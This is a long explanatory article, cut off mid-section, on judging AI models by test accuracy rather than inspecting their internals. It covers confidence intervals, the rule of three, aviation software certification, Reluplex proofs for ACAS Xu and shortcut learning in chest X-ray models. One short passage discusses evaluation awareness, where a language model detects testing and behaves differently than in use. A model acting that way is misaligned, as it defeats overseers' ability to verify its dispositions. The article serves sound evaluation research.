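# Judging AI Models by Test Accuracy Instead of Inspecting Their Internals

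## How a model is judged by test accuracy, and what inspection would add

Test accuracy is the share of test cases on which an AI model gives the correct output. Companies, hospitals and public agencies use it, or similar measures, to decide whether a model is fit for use. This is a form of behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, in which the tester chooses inputs and looks at the outputs without examining how the model produced them. The alternative is to inspect the model's internals, meaning the numbers stored in it and the calculations it performs with them. Few people can do that well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on inspecting models, describes testing on held-out inputs as the default way to assess such systems.

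### Why testers do not simply read the model

A programmer writes each line of a conventional program for a reason, and another programmer can read the lines and work out what will happen when, say, a temperature reading passes a limit. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, also runs on program code, but that code is short and general. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. A model that recognises tumours differs from one that translates Finnish mostly in its weights. There may be billions of them, and a training algorithm, not a person, chose their values. It adjusted them little by little until the outputs came close to the right answers on a large stock of examples. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns and not what it learns.

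Printing out the weights therefore explains very little. Researchers have found some neurons, the single units of a network, that each stand for one thing, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that have no connection a person can see. This means a reader cannot go through a network unit by unit as one goes through a program line by line. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) points out that engineers have a mathematical account of how each instruction in ordinary software changes the state of the machine, and that they can use it to prove that a program has certain properties. Neural networks are mathematical functions too, but nobody has a comparable account that would support proofs of safety for a whole system. Narrower proofs exist, for example that small, specified changes to an input will not change the output.

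Developers judge a model by testing it on held-out examples instead of inspecting its internals. They set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and then count how often it is right on the ones they set aside. The separation matters because a model that had only memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the method's rise to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded years of work on translation and object recognition, with disappointing results, and needed a way to tell whether the field was advancing. In the late 1980s it began giving competing teams the same public training data and scoring their systems on data that none of them had seen.

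### The procedure, with an example

In a hypothetical case, a railway wants a model that looks at camera images of level crossings and reports whether a person is on the track. The railway first writes down the intended use, which is the full range of crossings, cameras, weather and hours the system is supposed to handle. It then draws 1,000 images at random from recordings of those crossings and keeps them away from the team that trains the model.

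Next it decides the correct answer for each image. Two people look at every image and record whether they see anyone, and a third settles disagreements. Deciding this is easy for this task and much harder for others. Sifakis separates systems whose outputs can be checked with a mathematical rule from systems, such as language models, whose outputs a person has to interpret. Whether an answer counts as fair or appropriate may depend on who grades it, in which case the model's score also depends on the grader.

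The railway also sets a threshold in advance, here 95%. The model gets 970 of the 1,000 images right, an accuracy of 97%, so it passes and the railway releases it.

A different thousand images would have given a slightly different score, and the railway can estimate roughly how different from the standard error of a proportion, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.97 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.0054, or half a percentage point. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 98%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. The whole interval lies above the threshold, so chance in the selection of images is unlikely to explain the pass. The railway would need four times as many images to halve the width of the interval.

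Freiesleben and Zezulka state the logic formally. The empirical error is the average loss over the test cases, where in this example a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. The expected error is the average loss over the entire population from which the cases came. The railway knows the empirical error, 3%, and wants to know the expected error. It can infer one from the other if the test cases had no influence on the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. The method's great strength is that this inference doesn't depend on how the model works. The same interval would hold for a neural network, a lookup table or an employee watching a screen.

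### What the average hides

Suppose that 970 of the images were taken by day and 30 at night, and that 20 of the 30 errors were on night images. The model is then right on 960 of the 970 day images, or 99%, but on only 10 of the 30 night images, or 33%. With so few night images, the second figure is a rough estimate, but even the top of its 95% interval, which runs from about 19% to 51%, is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. If the railway installs the same model at a crossing where half the images are taken at night, its accuracy there will be about 66%. Researchers call such a difference between the inputs in testing and in use a distribution shift.

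*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score sharply without improving the system.

An average also counts every error equally. On the railway, missing a person could cause a death, while a false alarm would delay a train. If only 30 of the 1,000 images had contained a person, a program that always answered "clear" would also have scored 97%.

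Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to break scores down by features that might matter and to publish the result on every test case. They cite a count in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues published all of these results. Breaking scores down would have exposed the night-time fault at once, but it works only for features that somebody recorded. If nobody had noted the time of day, the railway would have seen only the 97%. Scores for smaller groups are also less reliable, because each group holds fewer cases, and among many small groups a few will look bad by chance. A random test sample can still miss important conditions, because it reproduces any gaps in the original collection. Some failures can't be sorted by feature at all. In one study that Burnell and colleagues describe, an AI system outperformed six radiologists at breast cancer screening overall but missed several cancers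 that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily say why.

### When there are no errors at all

Suppose the railway retrains the model and tests it on 300 new night images, each with a person on the track, and it makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent successes is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, and advised using it for samples of more than 30.

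In the railway example, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so a model that makes no errors in the test could still miss one in every hundred people who stand on the track at night. Larger tests lower the bound only in proportion to their size. Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems must reach a failure rate on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Aviation engineers faced this difficulty long before machine learning.

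### What has to hold for the inference to work

These figures depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from the score. The test cases must come from the same mix of conditions as real use and be independent of one another. A thousand consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are nearly identical, so the formula would give an interval that is far too narrow. The labels must also be correct. If reviewers mislabel 2% of the images, a perfect model will score 98%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers will score higher than its true accuracy.

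The test set must also stay separate from the model's development, and repeated use weakens that separation. If twenty candidate models each have a true accuracy of 97% and make errors independently, the best of them will score about 98% on 1,000 cases by luck alone. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest, adjusts it and tests again on the same cases is selecting for luck each time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) deals with AI systems that revise themselves and use a fixed benchmark to decide which revisions to keep. It lists several recent studies in which this led to false promotions and worse performance in use. It proposes revealing only the decision to promote or reject, and dividing the permitted risk of error among all possible sequences of decisions. Ten such decisions have 1,024 possible sequences, so the standard of proof rises quickly as decisions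 accumulate.

In practice, the damage has often been smaller than the theory allows. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt notes that statisticians said test sets should be locked away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to use. Even so, the ranking of image models on ImageNet, the dominant benchmark of the 2010s, held up well on other datasets, even on a collection of noisy web images that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The rankings are therefore useful to a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better, but much less useful to the railway, whose threshold is an absolute number. Hardt adds that rankings are not as stable on the multi-task benchmarks that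 developers now use to compare language models.

One defence is to hide the test data from developers so that they cannot tune a model to it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets in July 2026. The hidden cases may still differ from those a model would handle in its intended use.

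Two further conditions concern the model. First, it must be the same one that the evaluators tested. Developers often update language models, and Barez and colleagues observe that once a model's weights change, its evaluation describes an earlier version. Second, the model must behave the same way in testing and in use. For most of the method's history this could be assumed, because an image classifier cannot react to being tested. Language models may be able to tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem that if a system adapts to the test setting, passing a finite behavioural test does not establish what it is disposed to do elsewhere.

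### Two meanings of accuracy

Even when the conditions hold, "97% accurate" can mean two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

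Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy therefore differ in their uncertainty. If the railway's model always gives the same answer to the same image, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 97%, because the railway ran every image in the set. The interval of 96% to 98% applies to generalised accuracy, because the thousand images are only a sample of those the railway might have drawn. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so their scores vary even on a fixed set. Evaluators can reduce this variation by asking each question several times.

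Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalised accuracy leads to wrong conclusions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer who assumes that the benchmark difference generalises may pay more for a model that is no more accurate on that wider population.

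Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and favoured the generalised linear mixed model, a technique from other fields that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It needs more assumptions than plain averaging but usually gives narrower uncertainty intervals. It can also show differences between results with the same average. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more between questions. A user could learn to avoid the table questions that the models tend to get wrong, whereas unstable answers call for a different precaution, such as asking more than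 once.

Generalised accuracy is the better guide for a deployer, but it covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and a general-purpose assistant will meet many other kinds. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a separate draft guide until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

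### Why passing cannot prove "always safe"

Besides knowing how often a model errs, deployers sometimes want to know that it will never do a certain thing, such as overlook a person in an image. A single image in which it overlooks someone disproves that claim, but a thousand successes leave open what it will do with the next image. Sifakis makes the same point about machine learning in general, that a test can refute a property but passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that the property holds everywhere.

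*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) makes the argument more exact by distinguishing prohibitions, which forbid a behaviour, from obligations, which require a system to be capable of one. A black-box tester learns only that the system has shown certain behaviours. A system that is also capable of forbidden behaviours could have produced the same observations, so the tester cannot rule it out. Tests can therefore refute a prohibition but never verify it. The reverse is true of obligations. If a toy fortune-teller must be able to answer "ask again later", seeing that answer once verifies that it can.

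The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many possible inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result is stronger, since it holds even for infinitely many tests. A system that gave a safe output to some input yesterday might give an unsafe one to the same input today, and observing it from outside cannot rule this out. A tester who assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, can treat each test as final for that input. But determinism is itself a prohibition, since it requires that the system never give two different outputs to the same input. The assumption therefore has to come from something other than the tests, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

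The designers of an image classifier with fixed weights can usually supply that knowledge, but the number of possible inputs then becomes the obstacle. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of only 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Testers of ordinary software deal with such numbers by assuming that a program treats whole groups of inputs in the same way, and they measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Sifakis argues that neither approach carries over to neural networks. Tests can activate every neuron without covering every situation that matters for safety, and AI driving systems that handled a hard scenario in simulation have failed in easier versions of it.

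This is consistent with the rule of three. Random testing can support a claim about a rate under known conditions, such as "fewer than one miss in a hundred, with 95% confidence", but no number of passes can establish that a model will never miss. Sifakis goes beyond this logic and concludes that, in practice, systems should stay out of roles where trust is essential until developers can establish the properties on which trust depends. One objection is that a driving test cannot prove a human driver safe either, and licensing authorities accept the remaining risk. Sifakis replies that examiners take a good deal for granted about a human candidate, including a working picture of the world and an understanding of what traffic rules are for, so a short test can sample the rest. Nobody has yet justified those assumptions for an AI model, and its behaviour on the test alone does not justify them.

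### What inspection would add

Inspecting a model's internals means examining its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) or the computations that link them, to learn how it produces its outputs. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain those computations in terms people can understand. Test accuracy measures how often the model was right on the cases tested. Inspection is meant to show how the model reached those answers, and therefore whether there is reason to expect the same accuracy on untested cases. Two models with identical scores can differ in both respects, for instance if one relies on a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the test data but has no bearing on the real task.

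In the railway's case, engineers might train a small second classifier, called a probe, on the first model's activations to see whether they contain information about a person in night images. If they do, the fault lies in what the model does with that information later. If they don't, the model may never have detected the person, and the railway would do better to check its cameras or training data. A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers switch off a component, or copy activations from one run into another, and watch how the output changes.

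Barez and colleagues consider this kind of analysis most necessary when a tester wants to find aims that a model's outputs do not reveal, verify that a capability is absent, or give assurances beyond the range of tested inputs. Black-box tests cannot establish most of these claims, but Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for inspecting internals are also far from doing so. An explanation may identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. Most methods for tracing a computation explain a single word or word fragment of a language model's output, while the behaviour of interest may extend over pages. Finding a mechanism does not guarantee that engineers can control it. The work is also slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and Barez and colleagues say the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

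## Aircraft software: what testing can show and what proof adds

US aviation rules require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the requirement works out to roughly one failure in a billion hours. When computers began to take over flight controls, engineers had to decide whether running a program and counting its failures could show that it met this standard.

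### How long the test would take

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, explains how software can have a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start. Its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If each input has a small chance p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula for anything that fails at a constant rate.

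Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10/−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about ten billion hours. A tester who wants to see it fail once should expect to wait this long:

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

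Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli say that a test can rarely use more than ten of them. Observing one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would have to run even longer. Aiming for a test with no failures does not help, because by the rule of three it would need about 30 billion failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think this strict requirement is reasonable. They cite a calculation that a system failing once in a billion hours has about a one-in-ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

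### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

Developers repair each fault that a test exposes, which improves the program. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Developers might then need to spend much less time watching the program run.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, on 11% after its second and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it. At ten inputs a second, the target for the ten-hour flight allows a failure chance of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input.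 For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data.

Testers find the common bugs first. Those that remain are rare, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose from 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it had not.

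Another remedy is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicted, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at the level aviation needs, because joint failures would be as rare as the system failures that were already too rare to measure.

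### What a failure-free record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude about a program that has never failed. If the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t₀ hours without failing is e^(−λt₀).

An observer with no prior knowledge might treat every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then weights each value by how well it predicted the clean run, that is, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Scaling these weights so that they add up to 1 gives the density t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the density gives the observer's answer:

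∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. It has a one-in-eleven chance of running for 10,000 more and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion more. An observer could give even odds on another billion hours only after watching the program run that long without failing.

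Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is artificially ignorant. Engineers usually know something about how a program was made. To allow for that knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini describe the starting belief, or prior, with two numbers, a and b, and the formula becomes ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the ignorant observer's formula again.

They then suppose that the program has run for 1,000 hours without failure and that the observer wants to give it a 50% chance of lasting another million. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Setting t₀ to zero in the same formula gives the observer's belief before the test, which was already a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. With a = 0.5, the observer has to start at 49.9%. Almost all of the confidence was there before the testing began, so something other than the test has to justify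 it.

### Where the starting belief could come from

The developer's past record is one possible source of evidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

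Engineers in other fields can often rely on safety margins. If they build a beam to carry more than it will ever have to, they can trust it under a normal load. Software doesn't allow this, because a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Simple designs, small changes to trusted designs, and mathematical proofs all help. But a proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining all this evidence would raise confidence only a little, and concluded that no method then existed for validating complex software to the levels of reliability required in aviation.

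Yet airliners full of software fly safely. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by what certifiers do besides testing. Certifiers examine how engineers specified, designed and built the program, and this gives them grounds to believe that it contains few faults or none. If they are 95% confident that it contains none, then after n hours without failure they can justifiably expect about 10n more, while an observer without that knowledge could expect only n. This result comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor knows. Certifiers can also proceed in stages. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and each safe year supports flying a larger fleet the next year. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early passengers bear more risk, but argue that the risk is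 tolerable at every stage.

In this account, testing multiplies a prior that comes from inspection. The tenfold gain depends on people being able to read the program and understand why it should work, and on future conditions resembling past ones. It may therefore no longer hold after a software update or in a new environment.

### Where testing is enough

Testing is still useful for the many systems that have easier targets or face fewer inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days, and one that receives an input a day in 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that this approach saves no time for a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

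A reactor protection system is the standard example of a system that rarely acts. It shuts the plant down when the plant approaches a dangerous state, so engineers measure its failures per demand rather than per hour. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) discusses the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where one target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Solving (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01 shows that 99% confidence in that figure takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and a simulator can run that many.

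That target was for a hardwired backup. The main protection system, which ran on software, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 4,600 tests without a failure would support that. Multiplying the two targets gives one failure in ten million demands, which *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports as the requirement for the whole protection system. The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently, which is more plausible for a hardwired circuit and a computer program than for two programs, because they have less in common. Plant designers had thus avoided setting too demanding a reliability target for the software. British guidance at the time also barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

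Littlewood and Strigini later said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. Faster computers had made much larger simulated tests possible since 1993. But with enough tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

Salako and Zhao show how much such doubts can matter by imagining an assessor who is mostly sure that the tests are independent but allows a 5% chance that their results are positively correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely. They calculate the lowest confidence the assessor could have, given these beliefs, that the system meets the target. As clean tests accumulate, this figure rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a longer unbroken run gives more weight to the explanation that the tests were too easy or the marking missed the failures. If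 the results were perfectly correlated, a system slightly worse than the target would pass any number of tests with a probability of about 0.9999. Not every assessor needs to be this pessimistic, but the calculation shows why more tests of the same kind may not help.

### What this means for AI components

In a report revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby say they think that in most current applications, certifiers could not treat an AI component as they treat other aircraft software. The usual method requires a detailed understanding of how the component works, which nobody has for a trained network. Without it, assessors have little to justify a strong prior and must rely on the test record alone.

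They advise building the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the AI. A conventional program, called a guard, checks what the AI does and overrides it when necessary. If an AI pilots a drone that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace, ordinary navigation and guidance software can check the drone's position and steer it back. Engineers can analyse the guard line by line without having to understand the AI's internals.

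This works less well when the guard has to recognise things. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must detect them, and the best tools for that are themselves neural networks. A simple emergency brake is easier to assure, but it acts late and abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a second, separately developed AI system so that the brake acts less often. They put little trust in the calculation that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times would both fail only once in 100 million, because nobody can show that the two fail independently.

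They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with seeking assurance in the AI component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They consider both worth pursuing. Their approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because engineers cannot design a specific guard before they know what people will use the model for. They accept that statistically valid testing may be adequate for an AI system where mistakes are less serious, though they say typical AI benchmarks do not meet that standard.

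### Proving a property of a network: ACAS Xu

Engineers have obtained a stronger kind of evidence for some small networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction and heading of an intruding aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

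Its designers had stored the right advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a prototype replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that fit into less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation, and uses the other five quantities to score each piece of advice. The system then selects the advice with the lowest score.

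Certifiers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed every one, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about two in a million. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches for a proof that certain errors cannot occur at all.

To prove that a network never gives a certain bad output, the Reluplex program searches for an input that would produce one. It writes the network's weighted sums as equations, one for each node. It then adds inequalities that define the region of inputs to check, and another that holds only when the output is bad. Any set of numbers that satisfies all of these is a counterexample. If no such set exists, the network never gives the bad output for any input in the region, including the infinitely many that testing would leave out.

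If the problem contained only simple equations and inequalities like these, a standard algorithm called the simplex method would solve it quickly. But each node in the hidden layers also applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLUs let the network represent complicated behaviour, but they also make the search hard. The solver can remove a ReLU by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the node's input is positive and one where it is negative, because the node follows a simple linear rule in each case.

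A toy network with one input, x, shows how this leads to a proof. One hidden node computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If x is zero or more, the second node gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, and together they cover every number in the range, whereas a million test inputs would leave gaps.

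Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes. Splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. Reluplex therefore delays splitting. It lets a node temporarily break the ReLU rule, adjusts the values to repair it, and splits only after repairing the same node five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values that each node can take. A node whose input can only be positive, or only negative, doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others.

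This is a form of inspection, since the solver reads every weight in the network, but nobody has to interpret what any of the 300 nodes represents.

### What the solver proved and what it found

One property concerned an intruder almost straight ahead, flying towards the aircraft. It covered distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would output "clear of conflict" anywhere in that region. The proofs took the solver just under eight hours and about 52,000 splits in total.

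One network violated another property. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, it was supposed to repeat that advice or report that the conflict was over. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and so disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault too, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For properties where the solver finished without finding a counterexample, it proved that no violation existed, which testing could not do.

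A third result shows that the property being checked can itself be wrong. The engineers expected that "clear of conflict" would never receive the worst score when an intruder was far away and much slower. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. On reflection, the engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice and so might keep advising a turn even when the intruder was distant.

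### The limits of proof

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so any solver should be expected to be very slow in the worst cases. Their solver timed out on four of the 45 networks for one property. It also timed out when checking that a network would never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large, a property that covered nearly all possible positions and speeds. The earlier specialised tools they describe had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes, so handling 300 was a large advance.

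The difficulty depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network. Another experiment tested whether the advice stayed the same when the inputs moved slightly from a chosen point. For one such point, the check took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1, on the same network. A claim that a verifier "handles" networks of a certain size therefore means little without details of what was proved and over how large a region.

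The solver can be wrong. It used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said their safeguards against rounding errors were not a full guarantee. Even a perfect proof of all ten properties they examined would not show that aircraft avoid each other. That would also require a proof about how aircraft move when they follow the advice, which the researchers left to later work.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, but still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that methods for guaranteeing robustness to small changes in the input had so far worked only on relatively simple systems, and could not yet handle the network that detects objects for a self-driving car.

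They also doubt that robustness is the right property to prove. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "an intruder straight ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody can define "a person on the track" in terms of pixel brightness. A verifier can prove that a railway's image model gives the same answer when each pixel changes slightly, but that answer may be wrong.

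## Chest X-ray models that were right for the wrong reasons

Nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixel brightness, so developers of medical image models have mostly relied on held-out test scores. Since 2018, several research teams have found that chest X-ray models with high scores were using shortcuts, such as features that identify the hospital. An earlier project that predicted deaths from patient records had a similar problem, which the researchers noticed because they could read how one of their models made its predictions.

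### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a patient who died, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

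The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

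The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but they could not read the networks to check. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried more about similar faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially intensive care, and a network might then have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

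By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that gave up little or no accuracy. It calculates a patient's risk score as

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw it if it is wrong. On 4,352 held-out patients from one of the original datasets, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. The new model also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same explanation.

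A held-out test could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that a model gains test accuracy by learning such patterns. The same model would suit a health insurer forecasting outcomes under existing care, but it would need repair before a doctor used it to decide on treatment, and the repair could well lower its test score.

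### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined whether models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a health care network in Indiana. They tested each model on held-out images from the hospitals it was trained on, and then on images from elsewhere, a step called external validation.

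| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The fall was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons. The exceptions were the two single-hospital models tested in Indiana, where the estimates are rough because only 39 images showed pneumonia.

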